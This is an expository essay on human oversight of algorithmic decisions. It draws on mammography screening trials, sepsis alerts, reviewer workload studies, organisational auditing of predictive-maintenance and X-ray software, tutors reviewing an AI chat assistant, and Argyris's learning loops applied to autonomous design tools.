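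Reviewers won't find the 20 missed cases by reading the flagged ones more carefully. The missed cases are among 9,330 that nobody opens, so someone who checked these at random would read about 470 for each one found. The office could lower its threshold to flag more of the missed cases, but reviewers would then have more false flags to read.

A real and more extreme case is the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of hospitals in the United States used to alert staff to patients who may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sánchez reports an independent test on 38,455 hospital stays in which only 12% of the alerts were right and the model missed two-thirds of the sepsis episodes. Staff had not recognised how poorly it performed because they saw its alerts one patient at a time and could not tell how often it was wrong overall.

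### One reader or two: the Swedish screening trial

The MASAI trial, described by Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, used a risk score to decide whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram. Each of the software's ten scores was meant to cover about a tenth of examinations, but only 7.2% of those in the trial received a 10 and went to two radiologists. The radiologists could see the score in their work list. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas in the image, but the marks were hidden at first, and radiologists were told to turn them on only at the end of their reading. They were also told to call back any woman in roughly the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false positive. Examinations the software failed to analyse went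 to two readers as usual.

With this procedure, radiologists found 338 cancers among 53,043 women (6.4 per 1,000), compared with 262 among 52,872 women (5.0 per 1,000) with standard double reading. The number of false positives hardly differed (772 and 765), and the radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings.

The single reader for low scores matters because the software gives some cancers low scores. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* tested the trial's version of the software on Norwegian mammograms. It gave the top score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had detected, but to only 45.0% of the interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed between screening rounds. If a programme let the software clear every score below 10 with no human reader, nobody would read the mammograms for about one in eight of the cancers that screening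 now finds. A newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the screen-detected cancers and 44.5% of the interval cancers, so the upgrade brought no improvement for interval cancers.

Showing the radiologists the score was meant to influence them. Hernström and colleagues call this a "beneficial bias". Readers who know that cancer is rare among low scores and more common among high scores should raise fewer false alarms at the low end and miss fewer cancers at the high end. The psychological mechanism is the same as in automation bias, and whether it helps depends on how informative the score is and how far the reader lets it override the image. The eye-tracking study shows the risk, because a low score on a real cancer could also make a reader less careful.

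Despite the instruction, the radiologists called back only 38.9% of the women in the top-risk group. This is what one would expect of good reviewers, given the invented example. Hernström and colleagues credit the radiologists' readiness to discard flags with keeping false positives low.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* gives the trial's final results on whether the lighter reading caused more cancers to be missed. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. This rules out a 20% increase, the limit the trial set in advance, but is compatible with no improvement.

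Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have surfaced in that time. Some may be cancers that the next screening round would have found when they were larger, and finding those earlier would be a real benefit. Others may be overdiagnosed, meaning that they would never have harmed the woman. The types of cancer are only partly reassuring. Most of the additional ones were small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and the trial found no increase in low-grade ductal carcinoma in situ, a non-invasive growth that may never do harm. But among the invasive cancers, the lowest grade increased most, from 67 to 100. Sánchez points out that the trial measured neither deaths nor overdiagnosis.

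The trial also compared one whole procedure with another, so it cannot show which part produced the gain. In ScreenTrustCAD, a study described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists instead read each image without seeing the AI's result, and any image above a set risk score went to a joint discussion even if neither had flagged it. Hernström and colleagues cite two earlier studies, from Sweden and Hungary, in which AI raised detection by only 4–5%, and suggest that the larger gain in MASAI may come partly from giving radiologists the AI's information as they read. That is plausible, but the studies also used different software.

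Many Swedish regions have started to use AI-supported screening. Lund University reports that the trial's leader, Kristina Lång, considers it easy to begin because, in principle, a region only has to connect the software to its existing systems. But the trial tested the software together with hidden marks, a second reader for high scores, and radiologists who felt free to reject a flag, so a region that changes these arrangements is using a procedure the trial did not test.

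### Judging before or after seeing the output

MASAI's hidden marks gave the radiologist a chance to form a view of the image before seeing where the software pointed. A radiologist who does this has searched the whole image, including places where the software found nothing, and can notice any disagreement and look again. Sánchez recommends a similar approach to diagnosis in general, in which physicians form their own hypotheses first, treat the system's output as one piece of evidence, and check whenever the two disagree. He presents this as a framework for thinking about reliance, not as a method shown in a trial to improve patients' outcomes.

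Hiding the output until the reviewer has answered is a cognitive forcing function, a feature that interrupts quick acceptance and makes the person think. Other examples are a delay before the output appears and a button the reviewer must press to see it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), an experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues cite, found that such features reduced overreliance on AI compared with simply adding explanations. However, participants gave the lowest ratings to the versions that reduced overreliance most. A deployer that chooses software by asking its staff which version they like may therefore get the one that protects least against overreliance.

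Reviewers who judge first can also err in the opposite direction, because people become attached to their own answer. In a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through complex written cases with their usual reference sources, and half of them could also consult GPT-4, a language model released in 2023. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Goh and colleagues suggest that physicians may have fixed on their first idea and dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it, or that they may have prompted the model poorly, but they tested neither explanation.

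Whether reviewers should answer before or after seeing the machine's answer depends on which mistake is more likely. If they tend to copy the machine, they should answer first. If they tend to stick with a worse answer, answering first may make them less willing to change it. An organisation could reduce the second problem by sending disagreements to another person, which need not add much work if disagreements are few. MASAI's radiologists could do something similar with difficult cases, which two of them then reassessed together. Among more than 53,000 women in the AI group, there were 2,023 such meetings, or 3.8% of examinations, about the same share as under standard reading.

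### Time per case and the cost of an override

A reviewer can only use independent judgement if there is time for it. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran four workshops in which groups of psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or just under 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about more selective approaches, such as working out where the AI was weak and looking there for points it should not have given, or concentrating on borderline grades.

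The participants said they wanted to know exactly what their job was, understand what the AI could and couldn't do, contribute something meaningful, and talk to other reviewers. The workshops collected people's experiences and did not measure whether selective checking catches more errors. But the first two requests are hard to dismiss, because a reviewer who doesn't know where an algorithm tends to fail can only spread their attention evenly, and 15 seconds a case allows very little attention to each.

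At that pace, a reviewer would finish the 670 flags in the invented example in under three hours, compared with about 56 hours at five minutes per flag. A manager who allows an afternoon for the work has in effect chosen the reviewer who clears 10% of the false flags, even if the written policy requires careful review.

Long runs of normal cases make the problem worse. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* notes that radiologists in screening programmes interpret hundreds of images a week, most of which show no sign of cancer. MASAI cut the number of readings by almost half, and Hernström and colleagues hope that radiologists will spend the time saved on more complex work with patients. A deployer could instead employ fewer radiologists, which would leave the remaining ones as rushed as before.

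Reviewers respond to the cost of disagreeing as well as to the clock. If accepting an output takes one click and rejecting it takes a written reason and a supervisor's signature, a busy reviewer will accept doubtful outputs even without any bias towards machines. In the deferral rule, this raises $E$ without anyone having touched the algorithm. The obvious remedy is to make rejection easy, but that has problems too. In 2011 Kentucky required its courts to use risk assessments in decisions about release before trial. According to Green and Chen, the tool recommended immediate release without a money payment for 90% of defendants, but the actual rate rose only slightly, to 35%, and then drifted back towards its old level. The judges could depart from the recommendations, and on a large scale they did. (This doesn't prove the judges wrong, but it does mean that the tool achieved little of what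 its supporters wanted.)

A more balanced approach is to make accepting a recommendation take as much effort as rejecting it. In an opinion article that Sánchez cites, Sokol advises clinicians to be able to justify either choice on grounds other than that the system made the recommendation, and to write down their reasons. This removes the incentive to agree and leaves a record of why people disagreed. It takes time, though, so it suits 40 difficult cases a day better than 400 routine ones.

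### Scores and reasons that a reviewer can check

A risk score can mislead a reviewer about how certain the algorithm is. MASAI's scores only rank examinations by risk, so a 10 out of 10 doesn't mean that cancer is nearly certain. In the trial, 3,800 examinations received a 10, and screening found 338 cancers in the whole AI group. Even if all of those cancers had scored 10, fewer than one in eleven of the women with the top score had a cancer that screening found. An experienced radiologist learns this from practice, but a benefits officer who sees "risk: 10/10" beside a claimant's name may well not realise it if the screen doesn't show how often such claimants turn out to be ineligible.

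A probability is more informative than a rank, but it isn't enough by itself. Participants in Green and Chen's first experiment saw the score as a percentage, but their opinions of its accuracy were unrelated to its actual accuracy. They had no way to learn which predictions had come true.

Many developers add explanations to a model's output, such as a coloured map of the parts of an image that influenced it or a list of the factors that raised a score. Sánchez is sceptical of explanations that a separate method produces after the prediction. These explanations only approximate what the model computed, small changes in the input can alter them, and different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same output. A persuasive explanation may raise a clinician's trust without helping them tell right outputs from wrong ones. Green and Chen cite earlier experiments in which people did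 no better with a simple, transparent model than with an opaque one, and different explanations did not change their accuracy.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, another experimental paper that Vaccaro and colleagues cite, offers evidence on the other side. It argues that people weigh the effort of checking an output against the benefit, and that explanations help when they make checking easier. This would account for much of the disagreement. For example, a loan officer can test the explanation "no income recorded since March" by asking for a payslip. If the explanation instead lists the relative weights of twelve factors, she can only decide whether to believe it.

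Sánchez offers a related explanation for why the recent medical trials had different results. In mammography and colonoscopy, the software marks a place and the doctor looks at it, which takes seconds. In one randomised colonoscopy trial of 685 patients, AI raised the share of patients in whom doctors detected a precancerous growth from 40.4% to 54.8%. In the GPT-4 trial, the output was a diagnosis in fluent prose, and to check it a physician had to do most of the reasoning that the model was supposed to save. Physicians could not easily tell when to trust the model, so its higher accuracy was of little use to them. He treats this as a hypothesis, because no trial has varied only the effort needed to check the output, and the evidence on open-ended diagnosis comes from a single trial with an old model.

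The hypothesis fits the arithmetic of overrides. An easy check lets a reviewer reject wrong outputs much more often than right ones, which the reviewer and algorithm together need to beat a good algorithm alone. The hypothesis also suggests that general warnings will not achieve much. In a further trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 physicians who had each completed 20 hours of AI training could consult a language model on six cases. The researchers planted serious errors in three of the model's answers for some of the physicians, who reasoned less accurately than the rest. The trial had no untrained comparison group, so it cannot show whether the training helped, but it does show that physicians who had learned about AI's weaknesses could still fail to recognise a wrong answer.

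## The work of checking and changing an algorithm inside an organisation

A reviewer who rejects a wrong output corrects one case, but the algorithm will repeat the mistake in similar cases unless somebody records it, finds the cause and changes something. Grønsund and Aanestad (2020), in *Augmenting the algorithm*, followed this work for two years at an organisation in the international maritime trade that had introduced an algorithm to support its data analysis and prediction.

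The organisation repeatedly changed how it divided work between people and the algorithm, although one might expect such an algorithm to replace the people who do this kind of work. It needed new roles, and it redistributed its existing expertise so that people could make the algorithm more accurate.

Grønsund and Aanestad divide this new work into auditing and altering. Auditing means generating a ground truth, a set of answers that the organisation treats as correct, and assessing the algorithm's output against it. Altering means changing the algorithm or how the organisation acquires its data.

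A sound audit starts with a sample of cases, including some that the algorithm did not flag. An expert works out the right answer for each case without seeing the algorithm's output. Someone then compares the two sets of answers and sorts the disagreements by cause, because mistakes that share a cause need a different response from unrelated ones.

The cause of an error determines what to change. Changing the permitted length of absence would not have fixed the Child Benefit match, because the travel records were incomplete. HMRC needed other data, such as the payroll records it had stopped checking.

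Auditing also helps explain why an organisation would reassign its experts instead of replacing them. Someone has to work out the right answers without relying on the algorithm, and the people who already know the job are usually best able to do this. An organisation that dismissed them all would save their salaries but lose its means of noticing when the algorithm went wrong. It would still need them after the launch, because markets and data change, and an algorithm that was accurate last year may not be accurate now. But their jobs aren't guaranteed, because an audit covers only a sample of cases and may need fewer people than the original work did.

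A single case can show that an algorithm may create work for experts, and two years of observation can reveal rearrangements that a short visit would miss. But one case can't show how often this happens, or that the organisation did better than it would have with fewer people, because there was no second organisation to compare it with.

### From a false alarm to a repair

*Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) describes how staff handled errors in the chassis division of a German car manufacturer, which employs about 1,500 people. The division was introducing predictive maintenance, in which software uses sensor readings to warn of breakdowns before they happen. Staff hypothesised from experience which readings precede a fault, and the software issued a warning when a reading crossed a threshold. During testing, many warnings were false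 alarms.

Each warning went to a plant operator, who had to inspect the machine on site. If the operator found nothing wrong, the inspection had revealed a false warning. Operators were meant to document what they did, and they and other specialists then considered whether to adjust the hypothesis or threshold behind the warning. A breakdown without a warning started the same process.

A hypothetical example shows why the team should look beyond the case that prompted the complaint. Suppose the software warns whenever a bearing is hotter than 70°C, and an operator finds a healthy one at 72°C. Raising the limit to 75°C would have prevented this false alarm. But the log contains 40 earlier warnings between 70°C and 75°C, of which 38 were false and two revealed real faults. If an inspection takes half an hour and an unexpected breakdown costs as much as 12 hours of inspections, the higher limit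 would have saved 20 hours of inspections but allowed two breakdowns that together cost as much as 24 hours of inspections.

The team might also find in the log that most false alarms came on days when the factory hall was hot. It could then add a sensor for air temperature and have the software warn only when a bearing is much hotter than the air around it. The new rule might remove most of the false alarms and still catch both faults. Before making the change permanent, the team can run the rule on the old cases and try it for a few weeks.

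Maintenance is a good setting for auditing an algorithm because later events often show whether its predictions were right. An inspection reveals a false alarm, and a missed fault eventually stops the machine. But when an operator replaces a part because of a warning, nobody finds out whether the part would have failed, although an engineer can examine it for damage.

Herrmann relies on company documents and four interviews for this case. These sources can show how staff dealt with false alarms, but not how much the staff's adjustments reduced them.

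### Who may change the algorithm

Managers at the car manufacturer worried that operators would adjust the software to give themselves less maintenance work. They considered letting only a few "key users" make changes and assign the resulting tasks. Operators objected that such people would be too far removed from the individual machines. Under the alternative, operators could try a change immediately, and a team of experienced operators, foremen and specialists would decide whether to keep it.

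Operators are the people most likely to know why an odd reading is harmless, but they also benefit from having fewer warnings to investigate. Letting them propose changes uses their knowledge, and having someone with a different workload check each proposal against the log limits the conflict of interest. Herrmann warns that without such a check, decisions about the software can become informal and hard to trace.

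His second case is a pump manufacturer whose customer service team monitors pumps at customers' sites. Older, rule-based software warns of known faults, and a machine-learning system looks for unusual readings that no rule covers. When the system reports one, service technicians and data analysts work out together what caused it, which may be a serious problem or only a rare kind of normal operation. If it is a problem, they protect the customer's pump and also add a rule to the older software.

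The team therefore changes the rules, and not necessarily the machine-learning system. A rule can show exactly which reading set off an alarm, so staff can check it. It also lets an organisation use an algorithm's discoveries without understanding all of its internal workings, but a written rule captures only as much of a discovery as the staff have understood.

Herrmann uses options that came up in the two companies to derive ten patterns for organising work around AI, though the last three are based more on the literature than on the cases. He presents all ten as possible arrangements, not tested recommendations, and an organisation can combine them.

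| Pattern | How it works | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Control-oriented workflow | A warning starts a series of steps that people approve or actively check | Approving many steps is monotonous and encourages too much trust |
| Top-down regulation | A few key users authorise every adjustment | They may lack time and detailed knowledge |
| Bottom-up improvement | Operators try out changes and a team decides which to keep | Decisions may be hard to trace |
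| Combination with conventional software | Staff turn the AI's findings into explicit rules | Managers may see this as unproductive |
| Shared explanation | Specialists work out together why the AI gave an output | It takes time during normal work |
| Organisational learning | Findings reach other departments, such as pump design | Formal reporting can slow the exchange |
| Communication | Several specialists discuss unclear warnings | Information has to pass between teams and shifts |
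| AI as a teammate | The AI takes part in the team's discussions | People may lose control |
| AI as a tool | An operator uses the output alone | The operator may not cope with the AI's complexity |
| AI as a sparring partner | Staff solve a problem first and then compare their answer with the AI's | Staff must be able to match the AI, or learn to |

Using the AI as a tool requires the least organisational work because it leaves out the routines for finding and fixing errors. An organisation that uses it this way assumes the tool is already reliable, which it can't know until it has audited the tool in its own setting.

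### Learning from a tool that someone else maintains

Staff in both companies could change at least some of the software they used, but hospital doctors often can't. For *How AI Helps to Compile Human Intelligence*, Pieper and Gleasure (2025) conducted 24 interviews about a Siemens Healthineers product that checks chest X-rays for five common findings, including nodules and fluid around the lungs. Most of the doctors they interviewed worked at a German medical care centre with 17 sites or at its affiliated hospitals.

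Here the development team mainly did the auditing and altering. Its radiologists examined images that the AI had already processed and established the ground truth, and the team reconfigured the product twice a year using new data and users' feedback. Radiologists at the centre noticed recurring errors and could report them, but they learned about the product's weaknesses much faster than the product changed. A radiologist who spots a new kind of mistake just after an update may therefore have to correct it by hand for six months, and colleagues who haven't heard about it may miss it.

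Radiologists also used the product differently from other doctors. They valued it for narrow tasks, such as finding a small nodule in the fiftieth image of the day, and some looked at its output only after writing their own diagnosis. Internists and surgeons relied on it more broadly when no radiologist was available, such as at night or at weekends. One internist said it made him "more awake or alert" and led him to look more closely. Because the developers had designed it to imitate a specialist's reasoning, non-specialists also learned from it which signs a specialist would look for.

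Pieper and Gleasure see this as one way specialist knowledge spreads, but it also creates a problem for auditing. An internist who has learned to read X-rays partly from the product is less able to judge it independently, like the intensive-care clinician Baum and Laux describe. Non-specialists were also less concerned than radiologists about the product's imprecision, because they were used to conflicting advice (radiologists often disagree with each other too). The doctors who depend on the product most may therefore report the fewest of its errors. A developer who relied on complaints would get a distorted view of those errors, and could correct it by having radiologists check a random sample of images from night and weekend shifts.

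The interviews show how people understood their work with the product, but not whether their diagnoses improved. Pieper and Gleasure looked for regular users and asked interviewees to suggest colleagues, so doctors who had stopped using the product are probably missing. They chose a single case because comparing several would have pushed them towards simpler patterns that fit every case.

In the maritime organisation, the two manufacturers and the care centre, an algorithm gave experts new work, so the first case is less likely to have been a fluke. But Herrmann and Pieper and Gleasure set out to study people and AI working together, so their cases are weak evidence of how often organisations dispense with the experts.

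### Oversight as a job

Checking an algorithm can also be a regular part of someone's job, and the quality of that job affects how well they check. Faas and colleagues, who ran the grading workshops described in the previous section, draw on an account in which an effective overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, self-control (which fatigue weakens) and the intention to do the work properly. A 20-minute exercise is a poor test of the last two, which may fade over weeks of similar cases.

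*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) is a three-month study of eight tutors on a university statistics course. The course gave its 159 students an AI chat assistant to discuss exercises with. Besides teaching and grading, the tutors read anonymised chats and wrote feedback on at least five a week, stating what the assistant should have done differently. Because they read the chats afterwards, their feedback could improve only later conversations.

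The researchers assessed the work by five characteristics, taken from a model of good work design known as SMART:

- Stimulating work offers variety and meaning.
- Mastery requires people to understand the AI and their own role, and to find out how well they are doing.
- Autonomous work lets people choose how and when to do it.
- Relational work connects them with colleagues and with the people affected.
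- Tolerable work has a manageable load and doesn't set the person's role against the AI's.

The tutors had enough autonomy and could manage the load, but they found the task repetitive and felt little mastery, and the work gave them little contact with students or each other. One complained that it was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons", because a tutor's job was to help students, not to monitor software. This suggests that fewer reviews would not have solved the problem.

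In week 9, the researchers made six changes, five to the interface and one to the assistant itself.

| Change | What it allowed or did | How it worked out |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation filter | Tutors could select chats by features such as length | Seven of the eight valued the control it gave them |
| Peer sharing | Tutors could post a chat with a comment for the others | It created a sense of community |
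| Feedback inbox | Tutors received comments on their own feedback | They wanted comments more often |
| Save for later | Tutors could set a chat aside | It attracted little discussion, but helped one tutor get advice from colleagues |
| Student messaging | Tutors could write to the student concerned | It felt more direct, but students could not reply |
| Change to the assistant | The researchers revised its instructions in line with the tutors' feedback | Tutors wanted this to happen continuously |

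Tutors read the assistant's chats and recorded what they disliked. The researchers then changed the assistant without retraining the model, by turning the recurring points into a new system prompt (the standing instructions a language model receives before each conversation). Its main instructions were to keep explanations of context short and to give hints that revealed less of the answer.

Afterwards, seven tutors rated their mastery higher than before and one gave the same rating. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the tutors had the new interface for only about three weeks, they had also gained practice, and there was no comparison group. All but one tutor rated their connection with others the same or lower, even though the tutors praised peer sharing. Faas and colleagues suggest that a little contact may have made the tutors more aware of the connection they lacked.

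In the final workshop, all eight tutors still questioned whether their interventions mattered. They had good reason to, because their feedback had changed the assistant only once. The lecturer had sensibly wanted to check that the feedback was good enough before letting it affect students, but this meant that most of the tutors' work had no immediate effect. A more encouraging screen might have improved their morale without giving them more influence.

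The tutors also lacked an agreed standard. One realised that he had treated something as a problem in one chat and its opposite as a problem in another. Even updating the prompt would have left open whose view of a good hint the assistant should follow. Faas and colleagues argue that an interface can show tutors where they disagree but can't settle what the assistant ought to do. The teaching team or someone else in charge has to make that decision and take responsibility for it, or it will fall to whichever tutor happens to open the chat.

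Reviewing large numbers of AI interactions after they happen will probably become more common, as Faas and colleagues expect, because people can't watch many autonomous agents in real time. They cite two other field studies of such work, Ehsan and colleagues' year-long study of radiation oncology and Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews with developers who oversee software agents. By their account, both mainly describe harm to mastery and autonomy. They also cite Dhanorkar and colleagues among researchers who found that automation made people's work denser and more intense, when it had been expected to reduce their workload.

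Unlike the tutors, developers can often run an agent's code and see at once whether a correction worked. If their sense of mastery still suffers, showing people the effects of their interventions may not be enough to make oversight good work. Developers may also need to keep writing some code themselves, to preserve their skill and to have a basis for judging the agent's code.

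## The triple-loop approach to learning with autonomous tools

An organisation can correct an algorithm's mistakes for years without asking whether it gave the algorithm the right task. Chris Argyris, a Harvard professor who studied organisations, built a theory of learning around this distinction. *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems* (Argyris, 1982) defines learning as finding and correcting errors, and uses a thermostat as an example. In single-loop learning, a thermostat set to 68° corrects an error by turning on the heating in a cold room, but doesn't check whether 68° is the right setting. Double-loop learning revises the setting, or more generally the goals and rules behind an action, which is necessary if the people in the room are uncomfortable at 68°.

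Argyris thought that organisations mostly learn in a single loop, and that they design their information systems, quality controls and even audits of those controls for this purpose. He once advised the top managers of a large newspaper, who treated each other as rivals and insisted that a clearer structure and tighter financial reporting would reduce the rivalry. A year after the newspaper introduced both, some errors had disappeared, but the financial system now hid the harder ones. The managers who had most opposed discussing the rivalry admitted that the new system made it less likely that anyone could deal with it. One consultant's account of one client is weak evidence about information systems in general, but the mechanism is plausible because people can argue about budget figures instead of the quarrel behind them.

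Argyris also explains why people find it hard to revise their own rules. Practice makes a skill automatic, so people stop noticing the rules they follow and may report different ones. A designer who wants to change her approach must therefore first find out what it is, and with some software she must also find out what the tool's approach is.

### Why a tool's own model calls for another loop

In *Autonomous Tools and Design*, Seidel, Berente and colleagues (2019) apply Argyris's theory to designers of products such as computer chips and video games. In their version of the double loop, designers try out alternatives and correct errors in what they are making. They also reflect on how they work, including the goals, rules and reasoning that make up their mental model.

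An autonomous tool makes design choices, unlike an ordinary drawing program, which only supports the designer's work. Given some settings, it produces a complete layout or landscape, using an algorithm that contains assumptions about what a good one is. Seidel and colleagues call these assumptions the tool's "mental model", meaning only that they guide its output as a person's ideas guide their work. A designer using such a tool may get bad results even when her own ideas are sound, either because the tool's assumptions are wrong or because they don't fit hers.

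A poor fit is likely because the people who use a tool are rarely the ones who programmed it. Several designers may have different ideas of what it does, and none of these may be what the programmers intended. The programmers may also have moved on, along with the designers who advised them. Seidel and colleagues therefore add a loop for learning about the tool's model, which gives the following scheme:

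- In loop 1, the tool generates alternatives from a set of input parameters and scores them by predefined criteria.
- In loop 2a, the human designer evaluates the alternatives and revises the parameters, the tool's settings or the scoring criteria before the next round.
- In loop 2b, the program learns from the designer's feedback and changes its own model so that it generates better alternatives.
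- In loop 3, the designers learn about the tool's model, or the tool learns about theirs, from explicit feedback or from how they use it. People may also rewrite the tool.

An invented example shows why revising the parameters may not be enough. A designer wants a road between two towns in a video game, and her tool picks the cheapest route. A route of length $L$ and average gradient $g$ costs

$$L(1 + kg),$$

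where the designer chooses $k$, the penalty for steepness. One route runs for 10 km along a flat riverbed, and the other runs for 12 km across a hillside with a gradient of 10%. The riverbed costs 10 whatever the penalty, while the hillside costs $12(1 + 0.1k)$, which is never less than 12. She can try every penalty from zero upwards and the road will still lie in the river.

Loop 2b wouldn't help either if the program could learn only by adjusting $k$. But the designer can learn from her failures that the tool's model counts length and steepness and ignores water, which is learning in loop 3. A programmer can then multiply the cost of any route through water by a factor. With $k = 1$ the hillside costs 13.2, so a factor above 1.32 moves the road out of the river.

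The boundaries between the loops are less clear than in the list. Seidel and colleagues define revising the parameters as part of loop 2a, but when they describe designers' practices, they put it in loop 1 and keep loop 2 for changes in mental models. The later usage is closer to Argyris's. A designer who raises the penalty because the last road was too steep is still correcting a result, as a thermostat does. If she decides that steep roads suit a game set in the mountains, she has changed her idea of a good road, though a log of her settings might look the same in both cases.

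Loop 2b also overlaps with the machine's side of loop 3. If a designer keeps rejecting straight roads and the tool begins to offer winding ones, the tool may have learned more about roads or only about this designer's taste. The difference matters when a colleague with different tastes uses the same tool.

### Chips, trees, a game world and Atari

Seidel and colleagues illustrate the scheme with four cases. In semiconductor design, companies including Intel and AMD use tools based on genetic algorithms, which generate many candidate solutions, keep the better ones and vary them to produce the next generation. The tool lays out a whole section of a chip, such as a cache or a USB port, in a run that chip designers call an experiment. The designer sets parameter values that direct and limit the search, studies the finished layout, and changes the values for the next run. Meanwhile, the tool's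 developers talk to the designers to learn how they change the parameters and what they assume, and rewrite the source code to remove inefficiencies and suit the designers' way of thinking.

This case illustrates loops 1, 2a and 3 well and shows that loop 3 can involve people outside the design team. It is a poor example of loop 2b because, although the search improves the layout during a run, Seidel and colleagues do not describe the tool as learning from the designers' feedback.

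Researchers at Adobe Labs had a different problem, with software that grows digital trees and bushes from seeds into mature plants. Designers had to adjust about 100 growth parameters together. Even if each parameter had only two settings, there would be $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, combinations. Adobe's developers used machine learning to reduce the parameters to three dimensions, each with its own slider, which made it easier for designers to match a given picture.

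The case illustrates loop 2a well because people can learn through practice what three sliders do. It illustrates loop 3 less well, because Seidel and colleagues suggest that designers' experience can help refine the interface over time but report no actual refinement. The sliders also work by sparing designers from having to learn the underlying model. However, three sliders can produce only a small part of what 100 parameters could, and someone who has used only the sliders may not know which trees they cannot produce.

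The best evidence for loop 3 comes from *Ghost Recon Wildlands*, an action game that Ubisoft published in 2017. *Autonomous Tools in System Design* (Seidel, Berente and colleagues, 2018) describes its development. In 2012 a small team in Paris began work on an unusually large game world modelled on Bolivia. The team had no autonomous tools at first, but gradually built them for erosion, roads, vegetation, rivers, caves, villages, power lines and other features. The road tool took a few waypoints, calculated a route between them that wasn't too steep, and reshaped the surrounding ground. Designers still made the most important places by hand.

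The tools' outputs depended on each other. For example, moving a road also affected the rocks and plants around it. Designers therefore worked on selected elements, and overnight the software checked what else each change affected, excluded what it did not affect, and updated the game world.

The designers learned which parameter values gave good results, for example which shrubs and foliage matched which terrain. When the tools could not produce what the designers had in mind, the team could change the tools and the assumptions in them. This is the same step from loop 2a to loop 3 as in the invented river example. The step was probably easier at Ubisoft than it would be elsewhere because the project team built its own tools, whereas most users would have to ask a supplier to change theirs.

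Loop 2b is again missing, because the tools mainly generated content with methods such as pathfinding, and machine learning was still only planned. The account is also a success story, and Benoît Martinez, who co-wrote it, was a technical art director at Ubisoft. His involvement gave the researchers inside knowledge but may have made them less likely to dwell on failures. The world-building team grew to more than 50 people, which the researchers call small for this type of game, but they don't directly compare it with a team that worked by hand.

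In the remaining case, researchers built a neural network that played Atari video games, taking the screen image as input and controlling the joystick with its output. It trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself according to the resulting rewards. It scored at least as well as humans in 29 of 49 games, but did poorly in games where a player must collect objects early that are useful only near the end. The researchers then modified the training algorithm, which significantly improved performance on difficult games, but the system still needed hundreds of hours of training.

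In the Atari case, the machine learns from the game rather than from a designer's feedback, so this isn't a clear example of loop 2b either. Seidel and colleagues assign the training to loop 1 and the researchers' changes to loop 2, although they counted rewriting a tool as loop 3 in the chip case. The scheme fits badly because it assumes that designers use a tool to make something else, but here the program is both the tool and the thing the researchers are designing.

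None of the four cases clearly shows a tool improving through feedback from the designer who uses it. The claim that people and tools learn from each other therefore rests mostly on evidence about people.

### Framing, evaluating and adjusting

If the tool generates the design, the designer's work changes. Seidel and colleagues divide the new work into three practices and name a main activity for each.

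| Practice | Main activity | What designers do |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Parameterisation | Decide what the problem is and how to use the tool, and form hypotheses about which inputs will have the desired effect |
| Evaluating | Process analysis | Judge the outcome, look for the source of any mismatch (such as an assumption in the tool) and test hypotheses about it |
| Adjusting | Modifying algorithms | Bring their own model and the tool's closer together by changing either or both |

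In the river example, the designer frames the problem when she chooses the towns and a penalty for steepness. She evaluates the result when she sees the road under water and begins to suspect that the formula doesn't account for rivers. The team can then adjust the formula, or adjust its goals and decide that a track through a shallow river suits the game. If it changes its goals, it may have discovered a better idea, or it may be settling for what the tool produced. The team can guard against settling by writing down what it wants before it sees the output.

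Evaluation takes time when a tool produces hundreds of alternatives. In their article on Ubisoft, Seidel and colleagues recommend automating part of the evaluation, so that software removes infeasible designs and promotes feasible, novel ones. The designer then sees only designs that meet the scoring criteria, so she misses any good ones that a faulty criterion rejects. She could find some of them by checking a random sample of rejected designs, just as an office can check cases that its algorithm did not flag.

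According to Seidel and colleagues, control over the design process is moving from the designer using the tool towards the tool and the model inside it. This gives more influence to the person who designed the tool and made the algorithmic choices in its first version. The designer using the tool becomes more like a coach who guides it, or a laboratory scientist who runs experiments on it.

The chip designer may still have to approve every layout, which would put her in the loop in the strict sense. But she can approve only layouts that the tool generates, and its developers have done much to determine what those are. Rejecting a layout won't get her a different kind unless she can change the tool or persuade someone else to.

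Seidel and colleagues give two conflicting accounts of what the new designers need to know. They first say that designers need to understand both the tool and the detailed anatomy of what they are making. Later they say that detailed knowledge of the product is becoming less important, and they use this to explain why software engineers are displacing electrical engineers in chip design. The first account seems safer. A software engineer may be better at choosing parameters, but someone who doesn't understand the physics of a chip may miss a fault that the scoring criteria don't cover.

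### Agents that tune and rewrite the tools

Software can now do some of the framing and adjusting in chip design. Ghose, Kahng and Pramanik (2026), in *Progress and Roadmap Toward an Automated EDA R&D Engineer*, describe agents based on large language models that work with electronic design automation (EDA) software, which is used to design chips. Some agents tune a tool's parameters, and one matched the results of Bayesian optimisation, a standard method, in about 40% fewer rounds. Others edit the tool's source code and test whether their changes produce better chips.

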